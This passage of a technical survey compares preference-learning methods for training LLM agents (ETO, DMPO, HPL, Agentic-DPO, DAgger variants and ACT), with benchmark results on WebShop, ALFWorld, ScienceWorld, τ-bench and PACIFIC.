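
The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100. The unseen tests contain variations missing from the training data, such as boiling lead where the training task was to boil water. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) adds the agent's own successful attempts to the expert data and repeats the imitation training. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains directly on the reward.

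| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO's largest gain over SFT was 12 points, on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks. The success rate on those tasks rose less, from 73.5% to 78.2%, which suggests part of the gain came from completing more subgoals within a task rather than finishing more tasks.

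RFT trains on the agent's successes but not its failures, so its lower scores support training on failures as negative examples. The comparison with PPO is poor evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because PPO finished far below its starting point on ALFWorld. Song and colleagues attribute this drop to unstable training and the all-or-nothing reward.

ETO's advantage on WebShop was smaller with newer models. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5 models, with GPT-4o as the expert and three random seeds. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, ETO beat SFT by 8.5 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 4.2 with a 7-billion-parameter one. On WebShop, the gains were 0.0 and 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 in the original experiment. When Chen and Yuille reran ETO in 2026, its scores on one benchmark of retail tasks varied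 widely between seeds.

### Why later rounds made the agent worse

The first two rounds of ETO improved the agent on WebShop and ScienceWorld, but further rounds made it worse. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second the agent performed worse than it had after imitation training alone.

Song and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. The set of expert trajectories is fixed and the agent keeps attempting the same tasks, so later rounds add little variety. They think ALFWorld's binary reward made the decline worse, and they suggest having GPT-4 construct more diverse pairs.

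Likelihood displacement may also contribute. ETO has no SFT anchor, and each round starts with a new reference model. If the log-probability of an expert trajectory falls by 5 in the first round and by another 5 in the second, the second round's loss reflects only the second fall, because the new reference model already includes the first.

A later experiment by an overlapping group of researchers fits this explanation. In *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on whole-trajectory pairs and pairs that begin at a particular step, with an added SFT loss on the chosen trajectory. The agent's WebShop score rose from 63.6 after one round to 71.3 after four, then dropped to 68.1 after the fifth.

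Removing the anchor reduced the best WebShop score from 71.3 to 61.8. On InterCodeSQL, where an agent answers questions by querying a database, the score fell from 61.3 to 31.7, below the imitation agent's 54.9. The researchers added the anchor because these tasks have far fewer correct actions than incorrect ones, so lost probability is likely to go to other wrong actions. They measured rewards, not probabilities, so the drop is consistent with displacement but does not prove it.

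### Training without experts

Song and colleagues also tried WebShop without any expert data. They skipped the imitation stage, sampled attempts at each task from the untuned Llama model, and paired attempts that earned different rewards. The untuned model scored 17.9. ETO alone lowered the score to 12.5, RFT alone raised it to 48.4, and RFT followed by ETO raised it to 51.2.

The poor result for ETO alone is unsurprising because the untuned model fully succeeded on only 7.5% of the test tasks, so the better of two attempts was probably still a failure in most pairs. Self-sampled pairs need a policy that can already do some of the tasks, which RFT provided.

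The experts contributed twice to the full method. They supplied the trajectories for imitation, which alone brought the agent to 63.1, and then the chosen sides of the pairs. Most of the gap between 51.2 and the full method's 67.4 already existed before preference training began, so the whole gap can't be credited to having an expert on the chosen side.

From those starting points, preference training added 4.3 points with expert pairs and 2.8 with self-sampled pairs. These gains are still hard to compare because the two agents differed in skill and had different failures to learn from.

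The missing experiment would start from the imitation agent at 63.1, sample several attempts per task, and pair the agent's better attempts with its worse ones. A score near 67 would mean the expert's text added little after imitation, while a score near 63 would mean it added most of the gain. RFT after imitation scores 63.6, but it cannot replace this experiment because it has no rejected side. *SDPO* includes a version of ETO that starts from imitation and uses only self-sampled pairs, but for role-played conversations rather than these environments.

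### Correct steps in failed attempts

Gao and colleagues show a failed ALFWorld attempt at putting a cool mug in a cabinet. The agent searches the room, finds a mug in the fourth cabinet and picks it up. It then puts the mug in the first cabinet without cooling it, concludes that the task is complete, and uses up its remaining steps. If this attempt is the rejected side of a whole-trajectory pair, training lowers the probability of the useful early steps as well as the mistake.

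Song and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of ETO, which is that it assumes the agent goes wrong from the beginning. *R³L* (2026) identifies the same problem in reinforcement learning with one reward per trajectory, where an error at the last step also counts against the correct reasoning before it. Late errors can be common in long attempts. *InT* (2026) found that in language models' reasoning, more than 60% of the first errors in failed attempts came after the 50th step. ETO's expert trajectories average between 5 and 14 turns, which leaves less room for late errors, but its agents can still go wrong partway through.

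DPO penalizes some correct steps in a failed attempt more than others. If the expert and the agent begin with exactly the same turns, the log-probabilities of those turns cancel in the loss, so they receive no training signal. From the first difference on, which may be only a word in the agent's reasoning, the loss lowers the probability of every turn in the failed attempt, including a sensible search of cabinets that the expert happened not to open. A similar turn in the expert's trajectory can offset some of this, because training raises the probability of that turn.

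*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends comparing individual steps instead of whole runs, arguing that most failed agent runs contain one bad step among mostly good ones. It estimates that pairing whole runs lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, a figure from a trajectory-level method called TGPO.

ETO's test gave the opposite result. Song and colleagues had the agent follow the expert's trajectory up to a given step, choose the next action itself, and finish the task. They then used the final reward to decide whether the expert's action or the agent's was better. With the learning rate and beta from the main experiment, the WebShop score fell to 8.3. A learning rate ten times lower and a beta of 0.5 raised it to 62.8, slightly below SFT. Mixing step pairs with whole-trajectory pairs gave 64.3, compared with 67.4 for whole-trajectory pairs alone.

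Song and colleagues suspect that the labels were inaccurate. The final reward depends on everything the agent does after the step in question, so a good action followed by a later mistake gets a bad label. The comparison also favours the expert. If the agent's action is as good as the expert's, but the agent completes the task from there only half the time, its action becomes a rejected example half the time because the expert's action gets credit for the expert's successful ending.

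Xiong, Song and colleagues addressed this by having the same imitation agent finish the task five times after each of the two actions and comparing the average rewards. For ALFWorld, they kept a pair only if the expert's action led by more than 0.5, meaning at least three more successes out of five. If the agent succeeds half the time after either action, chance alone produces such a lead in about 5% of cases. On WebShop, up to 82% of the resulting preferences agreed with a separate scoring rule for individual pages.

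Their full method scored 71.3 on WebShop and 74.7 on unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 67.4 and 72.4 for ETO. But these are the best scores from several rounds, and the ETO figures are identical to the original ones even though the expert data had changed. When Gao and colleagues trained both methods from the same imitation agent, the step-level method led by an average of only 0.06 points with the smaller Qwen model and 0.35 with the larger one. Better labels made step comparisons workable, but these results show little sign that step comparisons clearly beat whole-trajectory comparisons.

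### Giving early turns more weight

Shi and colleagues kept expert trajectories on the chosen side and the imitation agent's attempts on the rejected side, but changed the loss. Their direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO) gives each turn a weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\,\delta_t^w-\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\,\delta_t^l\right)$$

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T}$$

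Here $\delta_t$ is the change in a turn's log-probability relative to the reference model, and $T$ is the number of turns on that side. The setting $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weights decline. The first turn always has a weight of 1, and with $\gamma$ at 0.9, the last turn of an eight-turn trajectory has a weight of about 0.08. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, only the first turn counts.

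DMPO's weights come from changing the penalty for leaving the reference model. The usual penalty compares the actions the trained model and the reference model would choose in a given situation, whereas DMPO's compares how often they reach each combination of situation and action. This makes the normalising constant the same in every situation, and an adjustment for length then lets the constants on the chosen and rejected sides cancel. Shi and colleagues call the result a good approximation, because in general no loss can exactly optimise the underlying goal in a changing multi-turn environment.

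They also argue that the new penalty reduces compounding error by guiding the agent back towards the expert's path. It is doubtful that the final loss works this way, because it uses the same recorded turns as ordinary DPO and only changes their weights. Changing the weights cannot add an example of how to recover from a situation that neither trajectory contains.

Shi and colleagues first tested DMPO on noisy failures, which included attempts full of repeated actions or meaningless words. Across two models and five test sets, DMPO beat DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. DPO won the other two, both on the seen ALFWorld tasks, by 47.4 to 43.3 with Llama and 74.5 to 74.2 with Mistral.

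They then removed the noisy attempts and compared DMPO with their own rerun of ETO.

| Method, with Llama-2-7B-Chat | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 56.8 | 56.0 |
| ETO, rerun | 69.8 | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| DMPO, noisy failures | 66.6 | 61.9 | 58.4 |
| DMPO, clean failures | 70.1 | 72.4 | 61.7 |

Cleaning the rejected side raised scores more than changing the loss did. DMPO gained 3.5, 10.5 and 3.3 points from the cleaning, whereas its lead over ETO was 0.3, 3.9 and 0.6 points. A small $\gamma$ worked best with noisy failures, where the later turns were least useful, and a larger one worked best with clean failures.

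DMPO had a clearer advantage when failures were long. Shi and colleagues divided the noisy ScienceWorld failures into three groups by length, with the same number of pairs in each, and trained a Mistral model on each group. DPO's performance dropped quickly as the failures got longer, while DMPO's held up. This fits the earlier point that a long failure has a large total gradient. A thirty-turn failure has 3.75 times as many turns as an eight-turn success, but with DMPO's weights and $\gamma$ at 0.9, the failure's total weight is only about 2.2 times the success's.

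Averaging over turns removes the difference in total weight. *When and What to Teach* (2026) trains web agents this way on trimmed trajectory pairs, using the mean log-probability per turn.

Both kinds of weighting cause problems when the agent goes wrong late. DMPO puts the most weight on the early turns, which are correct in the mug example. Adjusting for length also stops identical opening turns from cancelling. Suppose an eight-turn success and a three-turn failure begin with the same turn. With averaging, that turn has a weight of one eighth on the chosen side and one third on the rejected side, so training makes this correct action less likely overall. Cutting out the shared turns before training would prevent this.

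### Comparing groups of actions

Gao and colleagues' hierarchical preference learning (HPL) splits each expert trajectory into groups of consecutive actions, a unit between the single step and the whole trajectory. A group might be going to the sink and washing an apple. From the point where a group begins, the imitation agent produces an alternative with the same number of actions, which becomes the rejected side. The agent then finishes the task five times from the end of each group, and the average final reward is used to estimate the group's quality.

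HPL trains on these groups, whole-trajectory pairs and step-level pairs, and adds an SFT loss on the expert data. Its curriculum starts with short groups whose estimated rewards differ greatly, then adds longer groups and closer comparisons. The results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were as follows.

| Method | WebShop reward | ALFWorld success, unseen | Average of all six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
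| SFT | 60.6 | 73.6 | 60.9 |
| RFT | 61.2 | 72.6 | 62.2 |
| ETO | 61.9 | 77.9 | 63.5 |
| Step-level method | 62.0 | 78.1 | 63.8 |
| HPL | 63.0 | 84.1 | 67.3 |

The step-level method, from Xiong, Song and colleagues, already combines whole-trajectory pairs, step-level pairs and an SFT loss, so HPL's 3.5-point lead must come mainly from the groups and the curriculum. Without the curriculum, HPL averaged 65.3, which suggests that the groups account for about 1.5 points and the curriculum for the rest. That split is rough because the scores come from separate sets of runs. Most of the improvement was on ALFWorld, where tasks divide naturally into stages such as finding, cooling and placing an object.

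The exact boundaries between groups had a fairly small effect. HPL reached its best average, 67.3, when GPT-4o chose the boundaries. Cutting where the agent was most uncertain about its next action gave 66.9, and dividing each trajectory into three equal parts gave 65.2, still above ETO.

The trained agent also outperformed its teacher, succeeding on 84.1% of the unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 32.1% for GPT-4o. Gao and colleagues had kept only the teacher's successful trajectories for ALFWorld, so the chosen side was far better than the teacher's typical attempt. The drawback of this filtering is that a task the teacher never solves contributes no expert trajectory. The chosen groups also all came from the expert, so HPL, like ETO, does not test whether the agent's own successes would have worked as well.

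Finer comparisons require many more attempts by the agent. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, ETO needed about 30,000 model calls and just over an hour to generate its data. HPL's group-level data took about 200,000 calls and between 3 hours 21 minutes and 4 hours 15 minutes, depending on how it divided the trajectories. The step-level method took about 750,000 calls and more than six hours.

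## Expert actions paired with one-step mistakes

Agentic-DPO, which Chen and Yuille introduced in July 2026, compares single actions without the many extra attempts that HPL and the step-level method need. At each step of an expert trajectory, it samples the policy's own next action and trains the policy to prefer the expert's. The policy never executes the sampled action, so building the pairs requires no simulator or reward. The method treats the expert's action as correct and any different action as wrong.

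Before Agentic-DPO, *From Novice to Expert* (Deng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) used the same basic comparison, applying DPO to the expert's action and the agent's own action at each expert step. Agentic-DPO differs in how it picks the mistake and how it keeps training stable.

### From an expert step to a training pair

Chen and Yuille first fine-tune the model on the expert trajectories and freeze a copy as the reference model. They then run five rounds of the following steps:

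1. Copy the current policy and draw a fresh set of expert steps.
2. At each step, give the copy the expert's history and sample four possible next actions.
3. Discard actions that a parser cannot read, and actions equivalent to the expert's (the same tool with the same arguments). If none remain, skip the step for this round.
4. Mark the expert's action as chosen and the most probable remaining action as rejected.
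5. Train on these pairs with DPO and an SFT anchor.

One expert step comes from τ-bench retail, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to serve a simulated customer of an online shop. The expert calls `find_user_id_by_name_zip` with the name Yusuf Rossi and the zip code 19122. Suppose the policy proposes these four actions:

| Proposed action | Log-probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same call with its arguments in another order | −1 | Discarded as equivalent |
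| A reply asking for the customer's email address | −3 | Becomes the rejected action |
| The same tool with the zip code 19112 | −6 | Not used |
| A call with a missing bracket | −7 | Discarded as unreadable |

The most probable mistake is the one the policy would make most often. Lowering the probability of a likely action also avoids much of the squeezing effect.

However, asking for an email address might identify the customer equally well, and the method would still mark it as wrong. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs in nearly the same way. It defends the assumption that the policy's proposals are worse on average by noting that its policy had no training on the tasks. That defence is weaker for Agentic-DPO, whose policy has already learned from the expert. *What Broke & Why* recommends a guardrail, a checker that passes or fails each step. The paper's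 pairs contrast a passing and a failing action from two attempts that reached the same page.

Sampling new mistakes in every round keeps the rejected side up to date as the policy improves. The 2-billion-parameter model benefited from several rounds before it began to overfit, while the 9-billion-parameter model peaked after one. Unlike in ETO, the reference model stays the same in every round, so a fall in the expert action's probability still counts in later rounds.

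Actions range from a short click to a long reply, so Chen and Yuille reduce beta for longer ones:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{0.008}{\sqrt{\max(|a^+|, |a^-|)}}$$

Here $|a^+|$ and $|a^-|$ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected actions. If the longer action has 25 tokens, beta is 0.0016, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 in ETO. After the log-probability gap between the two actions has widened by 20, the margin is only 0.032 and the pair keeps 98% of its initial weight. Training therefore keeps lowering the mistake's probability with nearly full strength for as long as the pair is in use, which makes the anchor more important.

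### Separating the decision from its format

If the expert writes tool calls in one syntax and the policy writes them in another, DPO can lower its loss by teaching the policy the expert's syntax without improving its decisions. Chen and Yuille prevent this by parsing each proposed action into a tool and its arguments, then writing both sides of the pair in the same format.

Even with matching formats, the policy could learn to favour particular strings, such as the name of a tool that experts often use. Chen and Yuille therefore write each decision in several formats, a method they call policy-preserving augmentation. One format uses the original syntax and another wraps the call in tags. A third renames the tools, so the example becomes `lookup_customer_by_name_zip`, and a fourth combines the tags with the new names. The instructions also use the new names, so the policy can still work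 out which tool to use.

They justify this by splitting an action's log-probability into a part $G$ for the decision $u$ and a part $H$ for how it looks in format $\phi$. The difference between the chosen and rejected actions is then

$$\left[G(u^+) - G(u^-)\right] + \left[H(\phi, u^+) - H(\phi, u^-)\right]$$

Changing the format affects only the second bracket. If its gradients average to zero across the formats, only the decision affects training. Using four formats does not guarantee this, but it makes it harder for the policy to rely on any one string.

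The researchers also vary the history by inserting three things before the expert's step: a wrong but valid tool call, an error message, and a remark that the previous call failed. The expert's decision stays the same, so the policy is trained to choose it after a mistake.

This works only if a program can parse and rewrite the actions. Conversation is harder because a human's reply and a model's may differ in tone, length and content at once. No simple parser can put both replies into the same style while preserving their content, so format remains a confound in conversational pairs.

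### Results on three benchmarks

StableToolBench tests whether a model makes the right tool call, and Mind2Web tests whether it picks the right click, text entry or menu choice on a recorded web page. The scores below are percentages averaged over three seeds for Qwen3.5 models with 2 or 9 billion parameters. DFT is a variant of SFT that reweights the imitation loss. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

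| Method | StableToolBench, 2B | StableToolBench, 9B | τ-bench, 2B | τ-bench, 9B | Mind2Web, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1 | 78.5 | 18.0 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| SFT with augmentation | 83.4 | 92.2 | 22.1 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| DFT | 85.2 | 93.0 | 25.4 | 33.0 | 55.6 |
| ETO | 85.3 | 92.5 | 28.5 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 88.6 | 32.1 | 40.0 | – |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 94.1 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

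Agentic-DPO and GRPO are effectively tied on τ-bench at 9B, since their scores have standard deviations of 3.5 and 2.5 points. The difference in training time is clearer. Compared with an SFT step, a training step took 1.6 times as long with Agentic-DPO and 13.6 times as long with GRPO, which needs new conversations for every update. Chen and Yuille attribute the 1.6 to processing both actions, so the figure may leave out the sampling at the start of each round.

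ETO's score of 20.9 on τ-bench has a standard deviation of 11.8, so some runs must have done far worse than others. Chen and Yuille attribute this to the high variance of comparing whole trajectories. That can't be the whole explanation, because ETO's standard deviation on the same benchmark was only about 2 points for the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models, and it beat SFT by 10 to 12 points on those models.

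### Where the gains come from

On StableToolBench with a 2B model, augmentation raises the SFT score by 26.3 points and preference training adds another 7.5. On τ-bench with a 9B model, augmentation adds only 2.1 points and preference training adds 17.6. But DFT scores 33.0 there without rejected actions, so a better imitation loss can produce more than half of the improvement over SFT.

The 2B ablations show that the StableToolBench gains also overlap. The perturbed test changes how a task looks, for example by renaming tools or adding irrelevant ones, without changing the correct decision.

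| Version of Agentic-DPO | Standard test | Perturbed test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.9 | 85.5 |
| Without augmentation | 88.0 | 76.6 |
| Without the SFT anchor | 72.5 | 68.2 |
| Without SFT before preference training | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Preference training and augmentation each achieve most of the improvement over SFT on their own. Preference training without augmentation reaches 88.0. In the full method, augmentation mainly makes the policy more robust, adding 8.9 points on the perturbed test and 2.9 on the standard one.

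Preference training could improve robustness by as little as 4 points or as much as 26, because the baseline score is uncertain. SFT with augmentation scores 81.1 on the perturbed test in Chen and Yuille's main comparison but about 61 in their breakdown by type of change, where scores varied by more than 20 points across seeds.

The parser rejected every action from the policy trained without initial SFT. Chen and Yuille say the policy drifted away from the required syntax before the preference pairs could help. This doesn't fully explain the failure, because the untrained model scores 45.2 on the standard test and so can already write valid calls.

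Without the anchor, training on the contrast alone lowers the policy's accuracy to 72.5, about 11 points below the fine-tuned model it started from. Likelihood displacement would predict this drop, but the experiment did not measure the probability of the expert's actions.

The anchor also makes it harder to attribute the 7.5-point gain to the contrast between expert and rejected actions, because it continues to train the policy on expert actions at steps where the policy proposed something different. For 25-token actions, the loss as written pushes up the probability of the expert's action 625 times as strongly through the anchor as through the DPO term. If the code averages the anchor over tokens, the ratio is 25. Training on the same steps with the anchor but no rejected actions would show how much the contrast contributes.

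### The argument that the anchor and the contrast agree

Chen and Yuille prove that the anchor and the DPO term initially push the policy in the same direction. Consider one expert state with a fixed list of possible actions, each with its own logit. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's probabilities for these actions, and let $q$ give probability 1 to the expert's action and 0 to the others. If the rejected action is a random sample from the reference model, the gradients with respect to the logits are

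$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{\beta}{2}(\pi_{\text{ref}} - q), \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \pi_{\text{ref}} - q$$

The factor of one half is each pair's initial weight. Averaged over many samples, the rejected actions follow $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both gradients point in the same direction. Adding the anchor with strength $\lambda$ only makes the step larger.

In practice, the rejected action is the most probable mistake and not a random sample. The two gradients then no longer have exactly the same direction, but their inner product is still never negative:

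$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+) + \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-)\right]\right) \geq 0$$

For example, if the expert's action has probability 0.6 and the rejected action always has probability 0.3, the bracketed term equals 0.7.

The result for the most probable mistake holds only while the policy still equals the reference model, the step is small, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. The most limiting assumption is that each action has its own logit, which rules out displacement, the problem the anchor has to solve. The drop to 72.5 without the anchor is much better evidence that the anchor matters.

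### The same kind of pair in another experiment

Liu and colleagues tested similar pairs on Qwen3-8B, sampling one action from the untrained model at each expert step. They trained the model on the pairs first, then by imitation, and finally with GRPO. The table gives success rates, except for ScienceWorld, where it gives the average score out of 100.

| Training on the pairs | ALFWorld, seen | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
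|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 93.6 | 41.4 | 33.6 |
| Agentic critical training | 96.2 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

DPO helped on two benchmarks and made no clear difference on the third. In agentic critical training, the model sees both actions in random order, reasons about them, and earns a reward for choosing the expert's. This worked better than DPO on the same pairs, so the pairs contain information that DPO does not fully use. The later imitation and reinforcement learning stages changed the policy again, which may have hidden part of DPO's effect.

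Extra imitation is a weak alternative explanation here. Three more epochs of imitation on the expert actions raised WebShop success from 28.0% to 31.4%, but left the ScienceWorld result at 22.0 and slightly lowered the ALFWorld result.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) uses the policy's proposed actions without a preference loss. The model explains why the expert's action is preferable to up to three alternatives, and SFT then trains it on that explanation. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, this method scored 30.9% on WebShop, compared with 28.0% for imitation alone and 32.0% for critical training followed by imitation.

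### Situations the expert never reached

Every pair in Agentic-DPO begins from an expert's history, so the pairs still miss situations that the policy reaches but the expert did not. Repeated sampling collects new mistakes from the policy as it changes, but always in the same situations. Chen and Yuille acknowledge this limitation. The errors they insert help only partly, because these errors are based on the tools in the trajectory and not on what the policy tends to do.

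Most of their results cannot show how serious the problem is. StableToolBench scores single turns and Mind2Web scores steps on recorded pages, so an early mistake never changes what the policy sees next. Only τ-bench requires the agent to continue from its own earlier turns.

Dataset aggregation (DAgger), an older imitation method, addresses the problem by collecting expert actions for the states the learner reaches. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) train a policy on expert trajectories, then let it act. The expert gives the action to take in every state the policy visits. The researchers add these state-action pairs to the dataset, retrain the policy on all the data and repeat.

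Their analysis gives bounds on how errors grow. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's. If the policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ on states from the expert's trajectories, then

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square arises because the policy has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ is instead the rate of disagreement on states the policy itself reaches, the bound becomes

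$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

$u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. DAgger achieves this bound, plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. In DAgger's bound, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, which may be higher than the error on the states the expert visits.

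With 20 steps, an error rate of 1% and $u$ equal to 2, the extra cost is at most 4 under the first bound and at most 0.4 plus the constant under DAgger's bound. DAgger's advantage depends on whether the expert can recover from a mistake. In the window-shades task, the expert can go back after opening the wrong product, so that mistake adds only a click or two. Buying the wrong product ends the task, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

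The quadratic bound describes the worst case for a given error rate, and imitation can do better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the shortfall grows at most linearly with the number of steps when training uses log loss, as SFT does. This requires an expert who always acts the same way in a given state, a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, and a model that can represent the expert exactly. Under those conditions, querying the expert during training gives no general advantage. Language agents often don't meet these conditions, because a small model may be unable to reproduce a stronger one, and both humans and sampled models vary their choices.

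Experiments with coding agents do show a growing mismatch. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared conversation histories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with those from models trained to imitate it. The distance between them dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DAgger to multi-turn agent tasks. At each turn, either the policy or a stronger teacher acts, with the teacher's share shrinking over time. The teacher labels every turn, whoever acts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 27.3% after this training and 22.9% after SFT on the teacher's successful trajectories. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%. As training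 continued, the SFT model also became less like the teacher on histories it had generated itself, while the DAgger model did not.

Lauffer and colleagues used a simpler arrangement in which the policy starts the task and the expert takes over at a random turn. They kept only attempts that passed the tests, and trained only on the expert's part. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 31.2% of the SWE-bench issues before this training. Training it on 3,000 pure expert trajectories raised the score to 36.0%, and replacing 1,000 of these with 961 mixed ones raised it to 40.0%. When they also trained on the policy's own turns, the score was only 31.8%, even though every attempt had passed the tests.

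Both experiments discard the policy's action at the points where the expert corrects it. Using that action as the rejected side would produce pairs in which the situation and the mistake both come from the policy. This requires an expert who is available to respond in any situation the policy reaches, which recorded trajectories cannot provide.

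## Human-written turns that give way to the model's own successes

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a model to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous and to answer when it is clear. Their method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), starts with turns from existing conversations on the chosen side and replaces them with the model's own turns whenever the model completes the conversation successfully.

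In one example from the ACT paper, a user asks for the total liabilities of a company, IMFT, and the table lists $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018. A model trained with SFT answered $909. A model trained with ACT asked which year the user meant, learned that it was 2018, and answered $1,305.

### The initial pairs

ACT starts with a dataset of conversations in which each assistant turn is labeled "clarify" or "answer". The dataset's turn becomes the chosen side, and Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, writes a rejected turn that takes the opposite action. For the liabilities question, the chosen turn would ask which year and the rejected turn might say "$909". For a clear question, the chosen turn answers and the rejected turn asks for unnecessary clarification.

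The policy has written neither side of these pairs at this point. Chen and colleagues could train on them with ordinary DPO, and they do so in one of their ablations.

### The training loop

Each time a conversation turn comes up in training, ACT updates its pair as follows:

1. The current policy writes one response.
2. A classifier, which is Gemini Ultra prompted with ten examples, decides whether the response asks or answers. If this differs from the label, the response replaces the rejected side.
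3. If the policy correctly asks a question, another prompted model plays the user and replies. The policy continues until it gives an answer.
4. A task-specific check compares the final answer with the dataset's. If they are close enough, the policy's whole continuation replaces the chosen side. Otherwise, it replaces the rejected side.
5. The policy trains on the resulting pair with DPO.

The table applies these rules to the liabilities question. The middle case is invented to show the remaining branch.

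| What the policy does | Chosen side | Rejected side |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "$909" immediately | The dataset's question about the year | The policy's answer |
| Asks which year, learns it is 2018, answers "$909" | The dataset's question about the year | The policy's question, the simulated reply and the wrong answer |
| Asks which year, learns it is 2018, answers "$1,305" | The policy's question, the simulated reply and the right answer | Gemini Ultra's "$909" |

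The policy writes one side of each pair. A failed response becomes the rejected side and is paired with the dataset's turn, while a successful one becomes the chosen side and is paired with Gemini Ultra's mistake. Chen and colleagues therefore call the method "quasi-online". They did not sample both sides from the policy because two samples might perform the same action, leaving no contrast between asking and answering.

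The policy's continuation becomes the chosen side if it is good enough, whereas the agent's trajectory in ETO has to be better than the demonstration. The dataset's turn remains available as a fallback for the next time the policy fails.

The middle case shares a weakness with ETO's whole-trajectory pairs. If the policy asks a sensible question but makes a mistake later, the rejected side includes both. The chosen side ends at the question and contains no example of how to use the user's reply.

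### Results with few conversations

Chen and colleagues tested ACT with 50, 100 and 250 training conversations from each of three datasets. PACIFIC contains questions about financial tables and text, and Abg-CoQA contains questions about written passages. The researchers built the third, AmbigSQL, by having Gemini Ultra make database requests ambiguous and write clarifying questions for them, so the chosen questions in AmbigSQL are synthetic.

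The policy in the main experiments was Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The table gives its results on PACIFIC. The action score averages the F1 scores for asking and answering. F1 combines how often an action is right when the model takes it with how often the model takes that action when it should. The answer scores measure overlap with the correct answer. All scores are out of 100.

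| Method | Action, 50 | Final answer, 50 | Answer after asking, 50 | Action, 250 | Final answer, 250 | Answer after asking, 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 | 86.9 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| DPO, Gemini Pro over Flash | 75.5 | 55.7 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 30.9 |
| DPO, Claude Sonnet over Haiku | 74.8 | 56.3 | 31.9 | 82.8 | 38.6 | 19.6 |
| IRPO | 67.7 | 56.7 | 34.4 | 85.4 | 58.4 | 40.3 |
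| ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 89.6 | 65.7 | 62.0 |

The two DPO baselines use fixed pairs in which a larger model wrote the chosen response and a smaller one wrote the rejected one. Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization (IRPO), a DPO variant, trains on reasoning the policy generates itself. IRPO scores low, so self-generated training text alone does not explain ACT's results.

With 50 conversations, ACT's lead over SFT is 13.7 points on answers that follow a clarifying question, but only 0.6 points on all final answers. Most PACIFIC questions need no clarification, so improving on the ambiguous ones raises the overall score only slightly. The scores for answers that follow a clarifying question also cover different questions for each method, because they include only the conversations in which that method's model asked for clarification.

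Choosing the right action and giving the right answer are separate skills. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) found that SFT on PACIFIC quickly improves the decision to ask, but final-answer accuracy stays substantially lower even when that decision is correct. They attribute the gap to models misinterpreting the user's reply. A preference pair that only contrasts asking with answering does little to address this.

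On AmbigSQL, ACT's advantage over SFT nearly disappeared as the data grew. With 50 conversations, the final database query returned the right result in 43.6% of cases after ACT and 21.9% after SFT. With 250 conversations, the figures were 52.3% and 51.0%. SFT on all 14,000 training examples reached 63.1%, but Chen and colleagues did not run ACT at that scale.

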